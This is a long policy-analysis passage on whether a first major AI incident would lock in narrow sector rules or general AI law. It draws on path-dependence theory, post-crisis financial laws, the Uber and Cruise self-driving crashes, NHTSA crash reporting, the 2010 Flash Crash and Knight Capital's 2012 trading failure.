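In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book arguing against building superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) show how widely claims about an incident could differ. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might reply that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards,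 they might argue that the model was too stupid to notice and that smarter models are the answer.

Politicians can also use an event to justify a policy that has little to do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. In the same way, prepared politicians could use a minor disaster caused by a fairly simple AI to ban the development of superintelligence. Their example of a missed opportunity is COVID-19. The mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory was a good reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research continued in most of the world.

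These examples show that an event's subject doesn't determine the response. They are less useful for judging how often a response strays far from the subject, since people remember Iraq because the connection was so weak. A US president also has more freedom in foreign policy than an advocate of AI regulation is likely to have in Congress. I suspect that using an event to justify a law on a distant subject is possible but difficult, and that most advocates will settle for a law closer to what happened.

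### What each mechanism predicts

These mechanisms are useful only if the history of real incidents could contradict them.

| Mechanism | Prediction for a first major AI incident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy monopoly | If one agency clearly had authority beforehand, it acts first and its description prevails. Heavy publicity weakens its hold. | An established agency quickly loses a little-noticed incident to other bodies, or keeps sole control of a very famous one. |
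| Causal stories | New rules fall on whoever the accepted story blames. | Investigators blame the developer's training methods, and lawmakers regulate only the users. |
| Committee precedent | Later AI bills go to the committee that received the first, even when they concern other uses. | Later bills go to many committees according to their subjects. |
| Closeness | Rules change most in the field whose laws already covered the system. | General AI law changes while the sector's own rules stay the same. |
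| Venue shopping | The response resembles what organised advocates had ready, in whichever venue was friendliest to them. | Well-prepared advocates of general rules try several venues and still get only a sector rule. |

To test the prediction, we have to judge authority and closeness from the laws in force before the incident, and blame from what investigators and officials said before the new rules appeared. If we decide which field was "close" after seeing which one changed, or call an agency's control a monopoly only when it survived, the prediction can't fail.

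## Why do first responses last, and what undoes them?

Suppose an AI system gives several hundred hospital patients the wrong dose of a drug, and the health regulator responds by requiring a certificate for every AI tool that doctors use. Twenty years later, replacing the certificate might be far harder than it would have been at the start. Political scientists have borrowed ideas from the economics of technology to explain how switching can become so hard.

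### Increasing returns

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a mathematical model to show that chance events can then decide which technology an economy ends up with. That technology may not be the best one, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to displace it.

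Social scientists call this path dependence, though Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, warns that the term has come to cover almost any process in which someone can find increasing returns. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves it for processes in which each step in one direction makes it harder to switch to another.

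Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and the hospital certificate could meet all of them:

- **Set-up costs.** The regulator hires engineers and writes test procedures, and hospitals appoint compliance staff. A different system would mean paying for much of this again.
- **Learning.** Inspectors and manufacturers get better at the tests with practice.
- **Coordination.** The certificate becomes more useful once insurers, courts and hospital buyers all rely on it.
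- **Expectations.** Companies that expect the certificate to last design their products around it, which makes it more likely to last.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets rarely get stuck like this when a better option is available, because investors can profit by backing it early. Pierson replies that politics has no good equivalent. Nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital to build one, and a hospital that dislikes its regulator can't switch to another. Politicians also tend to face a reform's drawbacks before the next election, while the benefits arrive after it. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the pension system's long-term finances, calling them "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Lawmakers who expect to lose power also sometimes make their own rules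 hard to change, to keep their opponents from undoing them.

A rule also creates groups that depend on it. Laboratories earn fees from testing, and manufacturers with a certificate have an advantage over newcomers without one. Once organised, such groups can last a long time. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of the largest voluntary associations in American history. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept at least 1 percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups) as members for five decades or more. But Skocpol counted only associations that had already grown very large, so we can't infer from her figures how often a new group grows that large.

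All this could explain why the certificate survives, but not why it would block a general AI law, since a country can have both. Somebody would have to use the certificate to oppose the general law. Manufacturers might call a second set of tests wasteful, or the health committee in Congress might defend its jurisdiction. Set-up costs and learning could help the general law, since a new AI agency could hire the health regulator's inspectors. The legal scholar Kate Klonick has warned about switching costs in AI rules. Those costs will depend on whether new rules have to replace the old ones or can operate alongside them.

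### The Pólya urn

The standard model of path dependence is an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Here, red could stand for sector rules and blue for general ones.

Over $m$ draws, any particular sequence with $k$ reds has probability $k!\,(m-k)!/(m+1)!$. There are $m!/(k!\,(m-k)!)$ such sequences, so the chance of exactly $k$ reds is $1/(m+1)$, whatever $k$ is. In the long run, red's share $x$ of the urn therefore settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

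A first red draw changes these odds. It is more likely in the runs where red ends up with a large share, and the probability density of $x$ becomes $2x$. The chance that red ends in the majority is then

$$\int_{1/2}^{1} 2x\,dx = \frac{3}{4}.$$

If the urn starts with $n$ balls of each colour instead, the chance after one red draw is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{2n+1}}\binom{2n}{n},$$

which falls towards one half as $n$ grows.

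| Balls of each colour at the start | Chance of a red majority after one red draw | After three red draws in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

With ten balls of each colour, three reds in a row have roughly the same effect as a single red in the nearly empty urn. A first event matters most where few institutions exist. By this reasoning, the first major AI incident should have less influence in places that already have general AI laws, such as the European Union and California.

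But AI policy began with more red balls than blue, because most rich countries had regulators for medicine, cars and banks long before they had any for AI developers. If the urn starts with ten red balls and one blue, the chance of a red majority is 99.9 percent before the first draw and still 99.4 percent if that draw is blue. Sector rules could then dominate regardless of what the first incident was, and someone looking back might attribute this to the incident even though it was nearly certain beforehand.

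The model also leaves out large later shocks. Each draw adds one ball, so later events always matter less than early ones, whereas a real catastrophe might be like adding a hundred blue balls at once. The later shock needn't be an accident. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) finds that close elections, a bank megamerger and a pandemic have all set off major efforts to pass financial laws, and argues that it is nearly impossible to predict which events will.

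The model also doesn't allow balls to be taken out, whereas real governments sometimes reverse course deliberately. They find this easiest when the main difficulty is getting everyone to move at the same time. Pierson's example is Britain's shift towards metric units. Sweden did something similar in 1967, when it switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning.

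A red majority of 55 percent is at most a weak form of lock-in. Pierson notes that most political cases are probably closer to models with only two possible end points.

### Critical junctures

Driving also illustrates a more basic objection, which is that models based on small random events leave out power. Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers choose a side for themselves. A few chance events, such as a dog running into the road, put one side ahead, and everyone else then follows. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, point out that countries rarely settled on a side this way. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies then took it across much of Europe.

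Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period has to be short compared with the process it starts, so a decade might be a critical juncture for something that happened a century later, but not for something that happened the following year.

A critical juncture is always specific to an institution, so the months after the dosing disaster might be one for hospital AI but an ordinary period for the companies that train the models. If so, the claim about AI could fail fairly harmlessly. The health regulator would lock in its certificate, but the question of how to regulate developers would stay as open as before.

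A critical juncture does not have to produce change. Sometimes people seriously consider an alternative and then return to the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to study these near misses too, because studying only the crises that changed an institution gives a distorted idea of which decisions mattered.

### Change without repeal

A rule's effects can change even if nobody repeals it. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), the political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen describe several ways institutions change gradually, three of which matter here.

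Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones. Congress did this in financial law when it added the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to securities laws from the 1930s.

Drift happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. A 1986 US law let the government read emails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. This made some sense when storage was expensive and people seldom left messages on a server for long. Once people began keeping all their email for years, the same law let the government read most of it without a warrant.

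Conversion means using an old rule for a new purpose. For example, the US Supreme Court decided in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, although Congress had written its main provisions in 1970 mostly with smog and soot in mind.

In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker explains that which of these to expect depends on how hard it is to pass a new law and how much freedom officials have in applying the old one.

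| | Passing a new law is fairly easy | Passing a new law is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials have a lot of discretion** | Replacement or outright revision | Conversion |
| **Officials have little discretion** | Layering | Drift |

Hacker was mostly concerned with drift. Conservatives had largely failed to repeal the main American social programmes, yet the programmes protected people less well than before, partly because employers were cutting back the pensions and health insurance that the system relied on. Opponents of a larger welfare state could weaken this protection just by blocking attempts to update the programmes, without having to win a vote for cuts.

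In the United States, where passing an AI law is hard, Hacker's scheme suggests that a narrow first response would undergo conversion or drift. The rule's wording could determine which. If the hospital regulator may demand "any information relevant to safety", it might ask how the developer trained the model, and a rule about hospitals would begin to address the source of misalignment. A rule that lists twelve tests for dosing software would leave much less room for conversion. General rules can drift too. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing will miss a growing number of capable models as developers learn to train them with less.

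### The dispute over laws made after financial crises

Financial regulation has the longest record of laws passed after a shock, and two law professors have drawn nearly opposite lessons from it. Roberta Romano of Yale thinks such laws are usually bad and too hard to change, while John Coffee of Columbia thinks they are often needed and that the industry weakens them too easily.

*Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) starts from the pressure on legislators to act before anyone knows what caused the crisis. As Kingdon's model would predict, they pick up ready-made proposals. Sarbanes-Oxley, which followed a series of accounting scandals, required independent audit committees and restricted the other services auditors could sell. According to Romano, there was little evidence that such measures improved companies' performance or prevented failed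 audits.

Dodd-Frank, the main American law after the 2008 crisis, ran to 848 pages, compared with 37 for the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. It called for 400 new sets of rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano suspects that legislators delegate so much because they can then blame the agencies if the policy fails.

Mistakes are slow to correct because a repeal has to pass both chambers of Congress and get past the president. Glass-Steagall separated ordinary banking from investment banking, and Congress didn't repeal that separation until decades after many people had come to see it as a mistake.

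More time and expertise would not necessarily have helped. The central bankers who negotiated the international Basel rules on bank capital had plenty of both and faced much less press attention. Romano argues that their rules made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets. The Basel example is a warning for AI policy, where people often assume that experts would write good rules if politicians gave them time.

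Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law would last five or six years and state how to judge its success. A panel of independent experts would then recommend keeping, changing or dropping it, and Congress would have to vote on the recommendation even if the responsible committees did nothing. Thirty-five American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies in the 1970s. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Romano concedes that the research on them is limited and mostly qualitative.

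*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a different pattern, the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors and bank customers are numerous but badly organised, so the financial industry normally gets its way. A crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome the industry's influence for a while. In Coffee's account, hesitant implementation follows, then weak enforcement, and eventually changes to the law itself.

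Much of this had happened to Dodd-Frank by the time Coffee wrote *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018). Regulators had drafted its limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Congress had raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion possibly too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold.

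According to Romano, Coffee objects to sunset clauses because financial firms would capture the review and because the worst flaws in crisis laws get corrected anyway. Romano answers that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are also well organised, that businesses often disagree with one another, and that public hearings are harder to capture than an agency's technical decisions. Romano also finds the objections inconsistent, because an industry that controls the aftermath of a crisis would hardly stop at repairing bad provisions. But both objections can hold, because an industry that attacks every rule it finds expensive will get rid of some bad rules and some good ones.

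Coffee has the stronger argument about who benefits from expiry. Opponents of a law normally have to assemble a majority to repeal it, but if it has a sunset clause, they may only have to prevent its renewal. Stephen Breyer, before joining the Supreme Court, rejected sunset clauses for this reason and proposed that a programme should continue if Congress failed to act on a review. Romano would keep the expiry date but limit debate so that a Senate minority couldn't filibuster the renewal. That wouldn't stop a majority that the industry had won over while the public was paying attention to something else.

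Coffee and Romano disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Both discuss the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that auditors check companies' internal controls, which was very costly for small firms. Coffee considers the correction quick, since the regulator relaxed the requirement in 2006. Romano considers it slow, since Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms and had to pressure the regulator into much of what it did before then. Both accounts can be true, because a law may be hard to repeal even as its practical effect shrinks. That would be a particularly bad outcome for AI, because the law could keep the policy window closed while requiring little of developers.

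Coffee's explanation of why some laws last longer than others is also worrying for anyone who wants general AI rules. The laws that followed the crash of 1929 survived almost untouched for about fifty years, perhaps because the crash had produced vivid villains for them to target. Systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, is more abstract, and Coffee calls its prevention a "political orphan". Preventing AI misalignment looks like another political orphan. After the dosing disaster, voters would understand a rule about hospital software and might resent its repeal, but few would notice if a regulator quietly relaxed the testing of unreleased models. Narrow rules might then outlast general ones even if a legislature had passed both together.

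### Other countries and other industries

The dispute between Romano and Coffee is mainly about one industry in one country. Coffee observed in 2018 that Europe had been slower than the United States to pass reforms after 2008, but also much slower to undo them. Coffee suggested the reason was that no single election can change the direction of the whole European Union.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares governments' responses in ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some governments made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction, while others demanded more transparency, reorganised their agencies or tightened their standards.

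Germany and France reacted very differently to the Fukushima accident of 2011. Germany shut eight reactors that year and set a deadline of 2022 for closing the rest, while France kept nuclear power as its main source of electricity. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but its government extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. The country therefore changed course twice within about a year, in an industry with enormous set-up costs and powerful companies that depended on the rules. A determined government can still reverse course when increasing returns make doing so expensive.

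*Policy Shock* recommends that governments set up permanent bodies of expert investigators before a crisis, to establish the causes when one occurs and propose reforms. This addresses Romano's worry about legislating in ignorance, without putting the law itself at risk of lapsing. After an AI incident, though, investigators would need the developer's logs and training records, which a body set up to investigate hospitals or railways may lack the power to demand.

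## What did self-driving car crashes do to regulation?

Self-driving cars are a good first test of the claim because the harm happened in a sector with established regulators, and there is an unusually complete record of what the software did. The United States has had a permanent body of transport accident investigators since 1967, and in 2018 those investigators obtained an AI developer's logs after a death.

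### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. She was the first person to die in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle. Behind the wheel was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

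The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. It establishes causes and recommends changes but can't make rules. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software had classified Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
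| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None at first, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as newly detected. As a result, it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

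When the software finally registered an emergency, it delayed braking for one second and did not warn Vasquez. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it.

At that point the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. A car that starts at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ over a distance $d$ arrives at speed

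$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}.$$

Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have raised the impact speed to about 35 mph. Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. In a simulation Uber ran later, newer software identified her 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

Uber's engineers had chosen both the one-second delay and the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. The crash therefore revealed little about misalignment, in which a model picks up unwanted tendencies in training.

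### Blaming the safety driver

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Video showed her looking down for long periods, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. If she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether they were paying attention. It had also done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by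 drugs.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The county's own prosecutors had worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving detailed reasons, and returned the case. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show, and argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber left one person alone in the car.

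The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. Vasquez did neglect her job, and the NTSB had good evidence for its finding. But Uber had made one person the main safeguard in an emergency and given her long periods with little to do. If a company lets an AI agent act while an employee watches and approves its actions, the employee could be blamed for a disaster in the same way.

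### What governments did after Tempe

Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. Arizona's rules stayed the same, and in November 2019 other companies could still test there just as Uber had.

Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. The guidance asked companies testing above 25 mph to put a second operator in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application.

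Congress did not pass a law on self-driving cars. In September 2017 the House had approved the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have exempted many more self-driving cars from existing vehicle standards and stopped states from regulating their design or performance. The Senate had not yet voted on its version when Herzberg died, and that version expired at the end of 2018. The crash may have helped to stop it, though some senators had already objected. If so, the crash's main effect in Congress was to block a permissive federal law and leave the states in charge.

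### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was seriously injured, and the human driver fled.

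Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company told officials. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the next day's meetings with regulators. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact. At the meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, staff tried to show a video of the whole crash and planned to answer questions about it. Connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody pointed out the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency, both drafted by a paralegal, left out the dragging.

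The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees had deliberately misled regulators. But Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's more charitable account.

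California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the chief executive and other senior managers resigned. The company also recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday.

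The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

The federal settlement also gave NHTSA a detailed view of how Cruise developed and tested its software. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, required Cruise to report every 90 days on significant software updates, traffic violations, miles driven and the measures it used to decide whether its cars were safe enough. A sector regulator can therefore examine much more than the accident itself, at least once it has caught a company breaking the rules.

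### The Standing General Order

Cruise had to file its written reports under an order that NHTSA issued in June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) says the agency served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms. The order doesn't require private owners to report anything.

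The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" assistance, which can steer and control speed but needs the driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when the crash ended.

Companies must report the most serious crashes first. These are crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, they also include crashes after which a vehicle has to be towed. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

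The Trump administration kept the order but made it less demanding from June 2025. Some people had expected the administration to repeal it that year, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

| | Before the 2025 amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious crashes | Report within a day, update at ten days | Report within five days, update only if there is something new |
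| Lesser crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report | Monthly report, but no longer for some minor damage |
| Several companies responsible for one crash | Each reports | One report is enough, unless another company has different information |
| Month without a crash | Report anyway | No report |

Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, mostly those in which another vehicle hits a self-driving car and causes $1,000 or less in damage.

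NHTSA can use the data to spot possible defects. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says that reports about Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. But the data can't show which company's cars are safest, because the order doesn't collect the number of miles driven. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has half the crash rate of one with 10 crashes in 1 million, but its total is five times as high. Carmakers can also report only the crashes they learn about, so companies whose cars send back more data may appear to crash more often.

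Companies do not have to report near misses, even if a car's software lost track of a pedestrian for four seconds and the car missed her by a foot. NHTSA received suggestions to collect such cases but rejected them because of the extra work for industry. A near miss might reveal the same fault as a fatal crash, before anyone is hurt.

### Developments up to 2026

California responded to driverless taxis with more traffic rules. Police had no driver to ticket when one of these cars broke a traffic law, so a state law passed in 2024 let them send a notice to the company instead, starting in July 2026. In 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles also proposed rules that would allow driverless heavy trucks, require more data from companies and let officials restrict a fleet without suspending its permit.

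Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American robotaxi operator, has mainly dealt with the same federal regulator, NHTSA. It recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after collisions with gates and chains, and more than 3,000 that December because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Both recalls were software updates, so no car had to go to a garage. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

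Congress took up the subject again in early 2026 with a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would require developers to make a documented case that their cars are safe and would again limit what states may regulate. That May, NHTSA was still relying on the vehicle safety law of 1966, which it interprets as treating driving software as "motor vehicle equipment". This is an example of what Streeck and Thelen call conversion. The law, as amended, lets NHTSA demand reports from "any person", which allowed the agency to create a reporting system for AI without a new law.

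### What the crashes say about the claim

The crashes changed policy, but inconsistently. The death in Tempe led to new guidance in Pennsylvania but no new testing rules in Arizona. It is hard to credit that death with the Standing General Order, because the order came three years later and also covered driver assistance in ordinary cars.

Vehicle regulators kept control of the issue throughout, even though Herzberg's death was world news. This is evidence against the idea that heavy publicity weakens a specialist agency's control. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also investigated Cruise, but the criminal case was about honesty towards a regulator, not about AI. Pennsylvania's guidance covered the number and training of operators, which fits Stone's argument that new rules follow the accepted account of who was to blame.

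The third link is that the first response lasts, and the evidence for it is weaker than the long life of these arrangements suggests. The Standing General Order has been in place for more than five years, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. But vehicle regulators had authority over cars long before 2018, so the crashes didn't put them in charge. Their work also didn't prevent general AI rules. California suspended Cruise in 2023 and passed its law on frontier AI developers two years later. The EU's AI Act operates alongside existing vehicle law, which still sets most requirements for AI in cars.

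Some lessons from Tempe would have been useful outside transport, especially that a bored human is a poor safeguard and that a developer shouldn't remove one protection before it has a replacement. The NTSB sent its six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber. That is weak evidence that the lessons failed to spread, because the board's job is to improve transport safety. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make people who oversee high-risk systems aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But researchers had studied that problem in aircraft cockpits since the 1990s, so the requirement may have been written without Tempe in mind.

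### Were vehicle regulators the right ones?

Defenders of sector regulation can reply that none of this was a failure. The problems in Tempe concerned braking, test routes and driver supervision, all of which transport investigators understood. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off its roads within weeks because it already had a permit system. A new AI agency might have been slower because it would have had to learn about road safety first.

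That reply is convincing for the software in these two crashes. Uber's system could drive only on roads that the company had already mapped, and it would not have been used in other sectors, such as hospitals. A fault could cause harm only on the roads, so a road regulator could deal with nearly all the risk. The crashes are therefore a weak test of what would happen after an accident involving a general-purpose model.

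The separation between self-driving systems and general-purpose AI may not last. Waymo has published research on a driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. If companies start using such models on public roads, a vehicle regulator could order a recall of the cars but might have no authority over the same model in other products.

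## What did trading-algorithm failures do to regulation?

Uber's and Cruise's cars failed one at a time, but trading programs can do damage together even if each works as intended, because programs from many competing firms react to one another within fractions of a second. This happened in the Flash Crash of 2010. Two years later, a single faulty program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers.

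### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4 percent since the day before, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated and wrote a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the report at length.

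The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the selling to a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had sold some contracts manually and used programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

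The volume target was dangerous because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and try to hold little at once. At 2:41 they began selling what they had just bought, and soon they were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for instance, the program's target would rise from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500, even if no new investor wanted to buy.

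Other traders bought the falling E-Minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained, and the E-Mini had fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

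Some individual shares kept falling. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Only "stub quotes" remained, absurd prices that firms post to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, normally worth about $40, sold for one cent. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the market's temporary loss at $1 trillion.

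### Who caused it?

This was close to what Deborah Stone describes as the failure of a complex system, with no obvious person to punish, but people still looked for one. Daly recalls in *The Telltale Trade* that most people blamed high-frequency traders until the joint report pointed to the fund company's order.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the role of high-frequency traders using a record of every E-Mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. It classifies 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. On the earlier days, those 16 accounts made up about 34 percent of trading volume. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as before it. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

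High-frequency traders therefore probably didn't start the crash, but their normal behaviour wasn't harmless. Shortly before the five-second halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was dropping, and a rule against unusual behaviour would not have caught these sales because they were normal for these traders.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official explanation. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of placing large fake orders to push the E-Mini's price down, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

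### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. The details come from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's system divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether the old function could still stop. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace the function and reused the old function's software switch to turn the new code on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked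 the installation.

The next week, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated the old function, which kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. While engineers looked for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

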